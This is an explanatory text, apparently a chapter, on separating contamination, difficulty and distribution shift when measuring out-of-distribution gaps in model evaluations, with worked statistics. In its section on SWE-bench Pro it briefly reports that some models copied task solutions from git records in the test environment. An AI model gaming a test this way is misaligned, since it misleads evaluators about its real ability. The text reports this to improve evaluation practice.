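Some evaluators use overlap rates to argue that a test is OOD for models they can't retrain. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, built a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that nobody can list the categories missing from such a model's training data, so they looked for familiar objects that were probably covered poorly in training: objects at the margin of a scene or in an unusual form. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fits the image. Each model flagged an image-object pair if the score was very low or if another object's name fit better. The hard set contains the pairs that both models flagged, with about 18,000 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, correctly answered 92.0% of questions about ordinary pairs and 65.1% of those in the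 hard set, where guessing would score 50%.

Lin and colleagues looked for evidence that the pairs are OOD by examining 50 open models with published lists of training data. All 50 had trained on COCO, a photograph collection that also supplies some of the benchmark's images. Those images come from COCO's validation set, but the models had mostly trained on its training set, so a direct search would have found no overlap whatever the models had learned. The team therefore applied its selection rule to the training photographs as well. For each selected pair, it checked whether any text attached to that photograph in a model's training data mentioned the object. The share of pairs with a mention, including its margin of error, was at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models and at most 2% for 27. A further statistical test is meant to show that the pairs from the two sets of photographs have the same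 distribution.

This is good evidence that the training text rarely pointed out these objects in these photographs, but weaker evidence that the pairs are OOD in the usual sense. The models had trained on the photographs, and they may have learned the same objects from other pictures. The benchmark's shift is closer to a subpopulation shift, since the test contains more of the cases that training covered thinly. The paper also estimates that at least 89% of open models in general would pass the 5% criterion. That estimate looks too precise, because the 50 models are far from independent, and 19 are versions of InternVL.

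For closed models such as GPT-4o, the argument depends entirely on the drop in score, which Lin and colleagues found to be similar to the drop in open models. But a harder test would also lower scores, even if it weren't OOD, and the selection rule tends to select pairs on which CLIP and BLIP-2 do badly. Replacing either or both with other models of the same type changed accuracy on the resulting questions by at most 2.2 points. So the result doesn't depend on CLIP in particular, but the questions could still be hard for reasons unrelated to any model's training data.

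### New questions and later dates

An evaluator can avoid the search for overlap by writing new questions. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems OpenAI published in 2021. Many language models scored highly on it, but the problems had been on the web for years. For the new set, GSM1k, people wrote similar problems without help from any language model. Reviewers checked each problem, and other workers solved it without seeing the intended answer. After these checks and a final selection to match the magnitude of GSM8k's answers, 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts remained.

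As with ImageNetV2, the comparison depends on the old and new problems being equally difficult. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, a difference in difficulty of several per cent in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Two models that predate GSM8k also showed little difference between the sets, but models that old solve few such problems, which leaves little room for a difference.

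Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 points lower. Almost all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. This contrast is better evidence of inflated scores than the drop in any one model, because if the new problems were just harder, most models should have done somewhat worse. It isn't conclusive, since the strongest models could have solved slightly harder problems too. The models that did worse hadn't merely memorised answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

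To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave to the GSM8k test problems with how much its accuracy fell on GSM1k, since a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. The rank correlation was 0.36, which suggests that memorisation explains only part of the inflation. The abstract gives the same figure as a squared correlation. One of the models with the most inflated scores gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and the team suspects that the second model passed on information about GSM8k solutions. In contrast, the Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their published training data but showed almost no inflation. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark, or by keeping whichever version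 of a model does best on it.

The difference between a model's scores on GSM8k and GSM1k estimates how far the public GSM8k score overstates the model's ability on problems of that kind. It is not an OOD gap, because both sets are meant to represent the same distribution. Suppose a model scores 88% on a public ID test, would score 80% on fresh questions of the same sort, and scores 70% on an OOD test. The gap between the ID and OOD test scores is 18 points, of which 8 come from the inflated ID score.

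New questions stop being new once someone publishes them or a developer obtains them. The team kept GSM1k private at first but had to send the problems to companies to test their models, and it held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. It also promised to publish the set by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. A cheaper method is to have a program put new numbers into old problems. This changes the answers, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that had memorised the method for each problem would still do well.

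Evaluators can also use questions that first appeared after a model's training ended, such as those from a recent competition. If the developer has reported that date correctly and hasn't updated the model since, the model can't have copied answers from the competition itself. It may still have seen a problem that the competition recycled, and the questions may be harder than those from the earlier competition used for comparison. Testing an older model can help separate the effects of difficulty and exposure. Suppose a model trained before either competition scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while a model trained between the two scores 80% and 65%. The older model's drop suggests that the new questions are about 5 points harder, so about 10 points of the newer model's 15-point drop would come from its exposure to the old questions. This assumes that the added difficulty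 lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one is much stronger.

### Public and private sets in SWE-bench Pro

An evaluator with private test questions can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on public ones, but the difference can have several causes. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro illustrates the problem. In each task, the model receives a real software project, a description of a fault or missing feature, and a working environment. It passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests. The tasks come from the history of real projects, so the original programmers' solutions already exist, often on the public web.

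OpenAI had published an earlier benchmark of this type, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the new benchmark's 1,865 tasks form three sets:

- a public set of 731 tasks, which anyone can download;
- a commercial set of 276 private tasks from the proprietary code of start-up companies;
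- a held-out set of 858 private tasks, which mirror the public set but come from different projects.

Suppose a model solves 55% of the public tasks and 40% of the commercial ones. It may have learned some of the public solutions in training. But the commercial tasks may be harder, or the companies' code may differ from the open code the model trained on. A drop caused by that difference in code would be a genuine OOD gap, and it would matter to a company that wants to use the model on its own software.

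The held-out set helps distinguish these explanations. If the model solves 54% of the held-out tasks, contamination of the public set probably explains little, and the cause lies in the commercial code. If it solves only 41%, the public score is probably inflated, though the held-out tasks might be harder despite the attempt to match them. Even a score of 54% wouldn't prove that the model had seen none of the solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the commercial set as the only one with proprietary code, so the held-out projects may be on the web. Keeping those tasks private would then hide the descriptions and tests but not the programmers' solutions.

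Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* lists tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading. A model can fail such a task with a perfectly good solution. If b is the share of broken tasks, q the model's success rate on sound tasks and g its success rate on broken ones, its score is

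$$S = (1-b)\,q + b\,g$$

Suppose a model solves 80% of the sound tasks in both the public and private sets, and none of the broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks are broken, it scores 0.7 × 80 = 56% on that set. If only 10% of the private tasks are broken, it scores 0.9 × 80 = 72% on those, 16 points more with no difference in ability. If the model has also memorised the expected solutions to half of the broken public tasks, its public score rises by 15 points to 71%. An evaluator comparing 71% with 72% would find no sign of contamination, because the memorised answers nearly offset the effect of the extra broken tasks in the public set.

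The 10% in this example is invented, and the comparison needs a real figure for each private set. Outsiders can't inspect private tasks, so they have to rely on the owner's audit. As with relabelled images, the same reviewers should check both sets blind, and the evaluator can then recompute the scores on the sound tasks only. High scores on the broken tasks are a reason to look for leaked solutions, but they aren't proof of a leak, since a model can sometimes guess what a vague description meant.

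### Matching the test conditions

A model can also find the answer during the test. Programmers use a system called git to record changes to a project, and a record that extends past the start of the task may include the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from these records. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, altered the official test environment to prevent this, so its score is not comparable with one from the original environment, even on identical tasks. If an evaluator removed the records only from the private tasks, the difference between the public and private scores would look like contamination of the training data.

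Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and controls how much of the earlier work it can still see. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on SWE-bench Pro with the same simple harness, which offers only a command line. CAIS says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it does this to keep the comparison fair, because developers often use their own harnesses.

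A change of harness can produce a gap by itself. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 97% on the same puzzles with one that its developer designed to manage the model's working context. The 60% score is fairer for comparison with other models that used the standard harness, though the 97% score may be a better guide for a customer who will use the developer's harness. But if the public test were run with the developer's harness and the private test with the standard one, the scores could differ by 37 points even if the two tests were equally hard and the model had seen neither.

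## Choosing the in-distribution score to compare with

Even if a model has seen neither test and both tests ran under the same conditions, one test may be harder. In the WILDS wheat dataset, a model has to draw a box around every head of grain in overhead photographs of fields. The training photographs come from five European countries and the OOD test photographs from Australia and North America. A standard model scored 77.1% on new photographs from the European sites and 51.2% on those from the other continents, a gap of 25.9 points. But Koh and colleagues point out that wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and that crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the Australian and North American fields are harder in this way, even a model trained on them would score below 77.1% there.

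Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, and write S with an arrow for the score of a model trained on one and tested on the other. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

$$S_{P\to P} - S_{P\to Q} = \underbrace{(S_{P\to P} - S_{Q\to Q})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(S_{Q\to Q} - S_{P\to Q})}_{\text{shift}}$$

The difficulty part compares two models, each tested on the kind of data it trained on. The shift part compares two models on the same test cases, so only their training can explain the difference. The difficulty part can be negative, so the usual gap may understate or overstate the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the reference score should come from the target distribution wherever possible.

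### Five reference settings

The OOD score always comes from a model trained on P and tested on Q. Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the reference score.

| Setting | Training data | Test data | Target labels needed beyond the OOD test | Main bias of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target only | Target | A full training set | Can reward shortcuts that work only in the target |
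| Mixed-to-test | Training and target data together | Target | Some for training | Usually too low, because one model has to fit both |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Training distribution | None | Too high or too low if difficulty differs |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together | None | Ignores that some groups are harder |
| Random split | Random share of all data | Another random share | Some for training, but not from every domain | Difficulty may differ from that of the OOD test |

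Test-to-test matches the formula above, but Koh and colleagues did not use it for any of their datasets. For a fair comparison, the target training set has to be as large as the original one. With a smaller set, the reference score would be too low, and the gap would look too small.

The mixed-to-test comparison needs less data from the test distribution. For the wheat data, Koh and colleagues randomly split the test photographs from each session into two halves. They replaced some of the training photographs with one half, keeping the training set the same size, and tested on the other half. The mixed model scored 63.3% and the original model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. On that half of the test set, the train-to-train gap would be 77.1 − 49.6 = 27.5 points, so the shift accounts for about half of it and the difficulty of the test photographs for the rest. This division is approximate because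 only about 700 of the mixed model's roughly 2,900 training photographs came from the new regions. A model trained on more of them might have scored above 63.3%, which would attribute more of the train-to-train gap to the shift.

The choice of reference can also change which places look worst. The original model scored 16.0% on one session from Maricopa in the United States and 48.9% on one from Manhattan, Kansas. Measured against the European score of 77.1%, the gaps are 61.1 and 28.2 points. The mixed model scored 34.7% on the Maricopa session and 73.3% on the Kansas one. Measured against those scores, the gaps are 18.7 and 24.4 points, so Kansas has the larger gap. The Maricopa photographs have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the heads, so they are hard even for a model trained on similar ones.

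Train-to-train takes the least work, because both scores come from the same model. It is a reasonable choice if the domains were split at random between training and test, since neither set should then be harder on average. Koh and colleagues used it for the wildlife photographs because they had assigned the cameras at random. They took the reference score from photographs by the training cameras on days not used for training. Macro F1 was 47.0 for these known cameras and 31.0 for new ones. This score combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

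Random assignment makes two sets equally hard only on average. The wildlife data include another 32 cameras for choosing between models, and the same model scored 37.4 on them, 6.4 points above its score on the 48 test cameras. Part of that difference arises because the developers chose the model by its score on the 32 cameras and because the two sets don't contain the same species. The 16-point gap is large enough that Koh and colleagues expect it to hold under a stricter reference, though they recommend checking this. A 5-point gap between known and new cameras would have meant little, since the scores on these two sets differ by more than that.

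The average setting is used for subpopulation shift, where the OOD score is that of the worst group or something similar. In the product-review data, accuracy was 71.9% over all reviewers and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Most reviewers wrote too few reviews to train a model on, so the reference score cannot come from a model trained on the target reviewers' data. But accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile will normally be below the average even without a shift, if only because some reviewers write less clearly than others.

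For the molecules, each scaffold in the test set has only one molecule, so Koh and colleagues could not split a scaffold's molecules between training and test. They instead shuffled all the molecules and split them at random, which raised average precision from 27.2% to 34.4%. Many molecules in the shuffled test set still have scaffolds that are absent from the training set, so the 7.2-point gap is probably too small.

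### A gap that no model could close

A high reference score can come from a shortcut that is useless in the target distribution. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets for testing OOD performance on data recorded over time, includes a constructed example whose scores can all be calculated by hand.

Each case is an artificial signal with a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, and the model has to assign it to one of two classes. The high-frequency part indicates the right class 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency part does so 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

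Ordinary training favours the low-frequency part, because it is right in 85% of the training cases and the high-frequency part in only 75%. The model therefore scores 85% on new cases from the training domains. In the test domain, the low-frequency part is right 10% of the time, far worse than guessing, so the train-to-train gap is 85 − 10 = 75 points.

The model could not have learned anything from the training domains that would give it 85% in the test domain, where the stable feature is right only 75% of the time. With mixed-to-test, the model trains on all three domains, and the low-frequency part is right in only (80 + 90 + 10) / 3 = 60% of the training cases. The high-frequency part is now right more often, so the model uses it and scores 75% in the test domain. The gap is 75 − 10 = 65 points, and a model that relied on the stable feature would close all of it. When Gagnon-Audet and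 colleagues trained real networks this way, they measured 74.5% and 9.8%.

Test-to-test gives the largest gap. A model trained only on the test domain could learn to predict the opposite of what the low-frequency part suggests and be right 90% of the time, which makes the gap 80 points. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues object to test-to-test because of such cases, while Koh and colleagues treat it as the ideal that mixed-to-test approximates. The two teams are answering different questions. A company that can train a separate model for the new setting could reach 90%, so test-to-test is a fair reference for it. If one model has to work in all three domains, it can reach at most 75%.

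A 75% solution exists, but a training method may not be able to find it without data from the test domain. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried nine methods. When they chose among the trained models by performance on the training domains, every method scored about 10% in the test domain. The best result, 63.7%, came from a method that penalises differences in loss between domains, and only when they used test-domain data to choose the model.

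Mixed-to-test can also set an unattainable target if the input reveals which domain it comes from. Another WOODS dataset uses short videos of coloured digits. At each frame after the first, the model has to predict whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even. The digits predict the label correctly 75% of the time. The colour does so 90% of the time at the first of these frames, 80% at the second and 10% at the last, which is the test domain. The mixed-to-test reference was 89.4%, well above the 75% achievable from the digits alone. The model had probably learned to reverse the colour rule at the last frame, which it couldn't have done without labels from that frame. A slide's stain may likewise reveal its hospital, so a mixed tumour model could learn shortcuts specific to the new hospital.

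### Comparing gaps across settings

These are some of the gaps Koh and colleagues published for ordinary training. Scores are percentages, except macro F1, which is out of 100.

| Data and score | Reference setting | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments, worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Tumour patches, accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
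| Wildlife photographs, macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Wheat heads, accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Cell images, accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Molecules, average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

The last column doesn't reliably rank how badly each shift hurts performance, because the gaps aren't all measured in the same way. The tumour classifier's gap is 9.2 points larger than the wheat model's, but its shift may not be more harmful. Koh and colleagues measured the gap in two ways for three of the datasets, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

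| Data | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 77.1 − 51.2 = 25.9 | 63.3 − 49.6 = 13.7 |
| Tumour patches | 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 | 82.9 − 71.0 = 11.9 |
| Cell images | 35.9 − 29.9 = 6.0 | 39.8 − 29.9 = 9.9 |

The wheat gap is larger than the tumour gap in both columns, but only by 3.0 and 1.8 points. The tumour scores vary by several points between training runs, so the true order is uncertain. But the tumour classifier's lead of 9.2 points came entirely from the choice of reference.

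For the mixed-to-test tumour score, Koh and colleagues moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. One slide provides limited information about a hospital, so 82.9% is probably too low as a reference. The 93.2% is a generous reference because it was measured on slides already represented in the training data. The mixed model was tested on new slides from a hospital included in its training data, which is closer to how a hospital would use it.

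The cell images show the opposite pattern. They come from repeated laboratory experiments, and the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Train-to-train understates the gap because the reference test contains slightly more images of a rare cell type on which the model does poorly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that train-to-train exaggerates the effect of a shift.

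The reference score also depends on how developers choose the model. Koh and colleagues chose the tumour model by its accuracy at a fourth hospital, outside the training set. When they instead chose it by accuracy at the training hospitals, the ID score rose from 93.2% to 98.7% and the OOD score fell from 70.3% to 65.8%, so the gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points. For the wildlife photographs, the same change widened the gap by only 1.4 points.

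A point of macro F1 is not equivalent to a point of accuracy, even with identical settings. It is also hard to compare a fall from 39.8% when there are 1,139 possible answers to a fall from 93.2% when there are only two.

### The joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a two-class classifier can do on a new distribution. Let ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on P and Q, and let H be the set of classifiers that the training method could produce, such as all possible settings of one network's weights. For every h in H,

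$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[\varepsilon_P(h') + \varepsilon_Q(h')]$$

The distance d(P,Q) depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and d(P,Q) is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs. The joint error λ is the lowest total error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can have.

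The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on Q at most ½d more often than on P, by the definition of d. And on P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \ne h^*] \le \varepsilon_Q(h^*) + \Pr_P[h \ne h^*] + \tfrac{1}{2}d \le \varepsilon_Q(h^*) + \varepsilon_P(h) + \varepsilon_P(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

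and the two errors of h* add up to λ.

Mixed-to-test is in effect a search for h*, since it trains one model to do well on both distributions. λ is a minimum, so the mixed model's total error can't be below it, apart from sampling noise. The mixed tumour model was wrong on 17.1% of patches from the new hospital. If it were also wrong on 7% at the original hospitals, λ would be at most about 24%. This estimate requires the mixed model's error rates on both distributions, while the mixed-to-test gap uses only its error rate on the target.

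If the mixed model does well on both distributions, λ is small, and a single classifier could handle the shift. If it does badly, either H contains no good joint classifier or training failed to find one. Conditional shift guarantees a large λ. Suppose two hospitals give opposite labels to the same kinds of patch, and those patches make up a tenth of the cases at each. Any classifier will be wrong on these patches at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

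The bound is usually too loose to predict a score. In the frequency example, the shortcut has an error of 0.15 on the training domains, λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and ½d is 0.375 if the two parts of the signal err independently. The bound is therefore 1.025, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The true error is 0.90. For the classifier that uses the stable feature, the bound is higher, at 1.125, but the true error is lower, at 0.25. Both d and λ are properties of the whole set H, so they are the same for both classifiers and don't show which one generalises better.

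### People as a reference

Giving both tests to people is another way to check whether one is harder. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested them on images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. An answer counted as right if it named any object in the picture. The people were equally accurate on the two sets, while every model in the study did worse on ImageNetV2.

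One can subtract the human drop from the model's drop:

$$(S^{\text{model}}_{\text{ID}} - S^{\text{model}}_{\text{OOD}}) - (S^{\text{human}}_{\text{ID}} - S^{\text{human}}_{\text{OOD}})$$

If a model loses 10 points and people lose 4, the remaining 6 points can be attributed to the model's own weakness. For ImageNetV2 the human drop is about zero, which would attribute the models' whole loss to their own weakness. This may still be compatible with the finding of Engstrom and colleagues that the new images are harder because of how Recht and colleagues selected them. That finding relies on a measure of difficulty from paid workers glancing at grids of images, while the human result came from five people with long training, who may have found both the clear and the doubtful images easy. The human result is good evidence that the new images have recognisable content, but it doesn't show that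 they are only as hard for a neural network as the original ones.

Human accuracy is also not a useful reference for tasks that people can't do. The genetic treatments in the cell images often have effects too subtle to see, so people would probably score close to zero in every experiment.

### When harder problems count as out-of-distribution

The effects of distribution shift and difficulty are hardest to separate when the shift is a change in difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* tested whether language models learn to reason better when their training problems run from easy to hard, and found no consistent benefit. In one set of problems, each problem is a chain of statements about how many more objects one person has than another, and its difficulty level is the number of steps in the solution. The models trained on levels 1 to 5, which count as in-distribution (ID), and the out-of-distribution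 (OOD) test covers levels 6 to 18. The gap between the ID and OOD scores therefore compares tests that differ in difficulty by design.

The study trained the models on levels 1 to 5 in random order, with rewards for correct answers. It also tested them before this training. The table shows the study's published scores, in per cent, averaged over the levels in each range.

| Model | Before: levels 1–5 | Before: levels 6–18 | Gap | After: levels 1–5 | After: levels 6–18 | Gap |
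|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.6 | 8.2 | 55.4 | 96.2 | 43.6 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 90.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.2 | 29.5 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.4 | 77.0 | 21.4 | 99.2 | 81.8 | 17.4 |

The smallest Llama model already had a gap of 55.4 points before it trained on any of these problems, so training on the easy levels can't have caused it. After training, the gap was 52.6 points. All four models improved on the hard levels, and most of the 3B model's gap disappeared.

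A model that applies a rule equally well in problems of every length would still score lower on long problems than on short ones. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 91% of three-step problems (0.97³) and 69% of twelve-step problems (0.97¹²). *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* takes the remaining gap as a sign that language models struggle to learn the underlying rules, but this accumulation of errors could also produce a gap. The scores before training can't distinguish these explanations, because the models' original training data may also have contained more short problems than long ones.

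It would help to have a mixed-to-test reference, which means training the same model on levels 1 to 18 for the same number of steps and testing it on levels 6 to 18. If the small Llama model then scored 60%, about 16 points of its gap would come from the lack of hard training problems and the other 36 from the difficulty of the test problems. If it scored 95%, nearly all of the gap would come from the lack of hard training problems.

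### Choosing a reference when target labels are scarce

Evaluators should consider the purpose of the comparison before the number of labels. To find out how far a published ID score overstates performance in a new setting, they should use train-to-train, because the published score is the one to correct. Whether the new cases are harder or just unfamiliar doesn't matter for this purpose. To find out how much the shift itself lowers performance, they need a reference from the target distribution, and mixed-to-test is usually the only practical one.

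A few hundred labelled cases can be enough to make mixed-to-test worthwhile. One WOODS dataset contains 13,674 recordings from phones and watches, used to predict whether the wearer is walking, sitting, cycling and so on. Only 370 recordings come from one model of watch. A network that had not trained on that watch scored 62.2% on it. Scores on the three phones are between 98% and 99% when those phones are in the training data, so using them as the reference would give a gap of about 36 points. When the training data included the watch, the network scored 80.6% on it, and using that score as the reference halves the gap to 18.5 points. With so few recordings from the watch, 80.6% is probably too low a reference, so the effect of the shift is likely to be between 18.5 and 36 points.

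A target case used to train a model can't also be used to test that model, but rotating the cases lets the evaluator use all of them for both. With ten labelled slides from a new hospital, for example, the evaluator can train ten mixed models, each on the original data plus nine of the slides, and test each model on the slide left out. This takes ten training runs rather than one. The evaluator should remove one original case for each slide added, so that the training set stays the same size, and test the original model on the same ten slides.

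If there are too few target labels even for that, all of them should go into the OOD test, and the reference has to be the train-to-train score. The evaluator shouldn't then attribute the whole gap to the shift, because the two tests may differ in difficulty. If the held-out domains were chosen at random, the tests are probably about equally hard. Otherwise, the evaluator can give both tests to people, or to a model trained on neither set. If their scores are much lower on the OOD test, that suggests the target cases are harder. Evaluators should always publish the gap with its setting, as in "13.7 points, mixed-to-test".

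## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

A gap of 13.7 points is an absolute difference between two percentages. The same two scores also give a relative drop, a ratio of error rates and a difference in odds, and which of two models lost more can depend on the measure used. Each of these figures needs a margin of error because it comes from a limited number of test cases and training runs.

### Scales for the same drop

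Suppose model A falls from 95% in distribution to 85% out of distribution, and model B falls from 80% to 70%.

| Scale | Formula | Model A | Model B | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | ID − OOD | 10 points | 10 points | Neither |
| Relative drop | (ID − OOD) / ID | 10.5% | 12.5% | A |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − OOD) / (1 − ID) | 3.0 | 1.5 | B |
| Logit difference | logit(ID) − logit(OOD) | 1.21 | 0.54 | B |
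| Probit difference | probit(ID) − probit(OOD) | 0.61 | 0.32 | B |

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit of p is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. The two scales behave similarly, and researchers often use the probit to fit trends across many models.

The absolute difference suits decisions in which every error is equally serious. If each model handles 1,000 cases a month, each makes 100 more errors a month than it would if its ID score held. The relative drop is the share of right answers lost, which makes sense if guessing would score zero. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%, so it is better to subtract 50 points from each score before calculating the relative drop. A then loses 10 of its 45 points above chance (22%) and B loses 10 of its 30 (33%).

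The error ratio is useful for planning how many people are needed to correct errors. A team staffed for A's 5% error rate would face three times the expected work, while one staffed for B's 20% would face 1.5 times. But the ratio is unstable near a perfect score. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.0% multiplies the errors by ten, though it adds only nine per 1,000 cases.

The logit difference is useful for comparing models that start from different scores. A's odds of a right answer fall from 19:1 to about 5.7:1, a factor of 3.4, while B's fall by a factor of 1.7. If A's odds had fallen only as much as B's, A would have scored 91.7%. The size of the logit difference is also the same whether one counts right answers or errors. However, few readers find it intuitive, and it is undefined for a score of 0% or 100%. On every scale, A remains the better model for the new setting, where it is right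 15 points more often.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For n independent cases marked right or wrong, it is the square root of S(1 − S)/n. With two separate test sets, the squared standard errors add:

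$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{ID}}(1-S_{\text{ID}})}{n_{\text{ID}}} + \frac{S_{\text{OOD}}(1-S_{\text{OOD}})}{n_{\text{OOD}}}}$$

With 1,000 cases in each set, A's gap has a standard error of 1.32 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the gap is 10 points, plus or minus 2.6. B's margin is wider, at 3.8 points, because scores nearer 50% vary more. Most of A's uncertainty comes from the OOD test, so even an unlimited number of ID cases would only reduce its margin to 2.2 points.

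On the logit scale, the variance of each score is about 1/(nS(1 − S)). This gives a drop of 1.21 ± 0.33 for A and 0.54 ± 0.21 for B, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

If the OOD cases are altered copies of the ID cases, the two sets aren't independent, and the evaluator should use the difference in score on each pair. Suppose A gets both versions right for 830 images, only the original for 120, only the blurred copy for 20, and neither for 30. The gap is again 10 points, but the margin falls to 2.2 points because some images are hard in both versions, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty.

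These formulas give intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right on a test, the formulas give a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% in this case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval did best on simulated right-or-wrong scores.

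Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference in accuracy between two small tests. The evaluator draws 2,000 plausible accuracies for each test from a beta distribution whose parameters are the numbers of right and wrong answers, each plus one. Subtracting the OOD draws from the ID draws gives 2,000 plausible gaps, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. The same draws give an interval for the logit difference. Medical imaging often uses other scores, such as the overlap between two outlines of an organ. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compares interval methods for that field and provides a decision tree for choosing one.

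The width of the interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, on the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that a model works at new hospitals is about generalised accuracy, so its interval has to allow for the choice of hospitals as well as the choice of cases.

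### Clusters and the design effect

Suppose A's 1,000 OOD cases come from ten hospitals, 100 from each. Cases from one hospital share a scanner and a staining routine, so the model tends to do well or badly on all of them together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in case scores that lies between hospitals. If average accuracy is 85%, even a ρ of 0.05 means that the hospitals' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, so roughly a third of hospitals would be below 77% or above 93%.

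To see the effect on the margin, let each case score have variance σ², and let any two cases from one hospital have covariance ρσ². The sum of m scores from that hospital has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The average of n cases, with m from each hospital, therefore has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

Survey statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 cases carry as much information as 168 independent ones. Multiplying the OOD part of the variance by 5.95 widens A's margin from 2.6 points to 5.6. The next table shows how the margin changes with the number of hospitals, with the same 1,000 independent ID cases.

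| Hospitals | Cases from each | Total OOD cases | Design effect | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50.95 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 4.3 |
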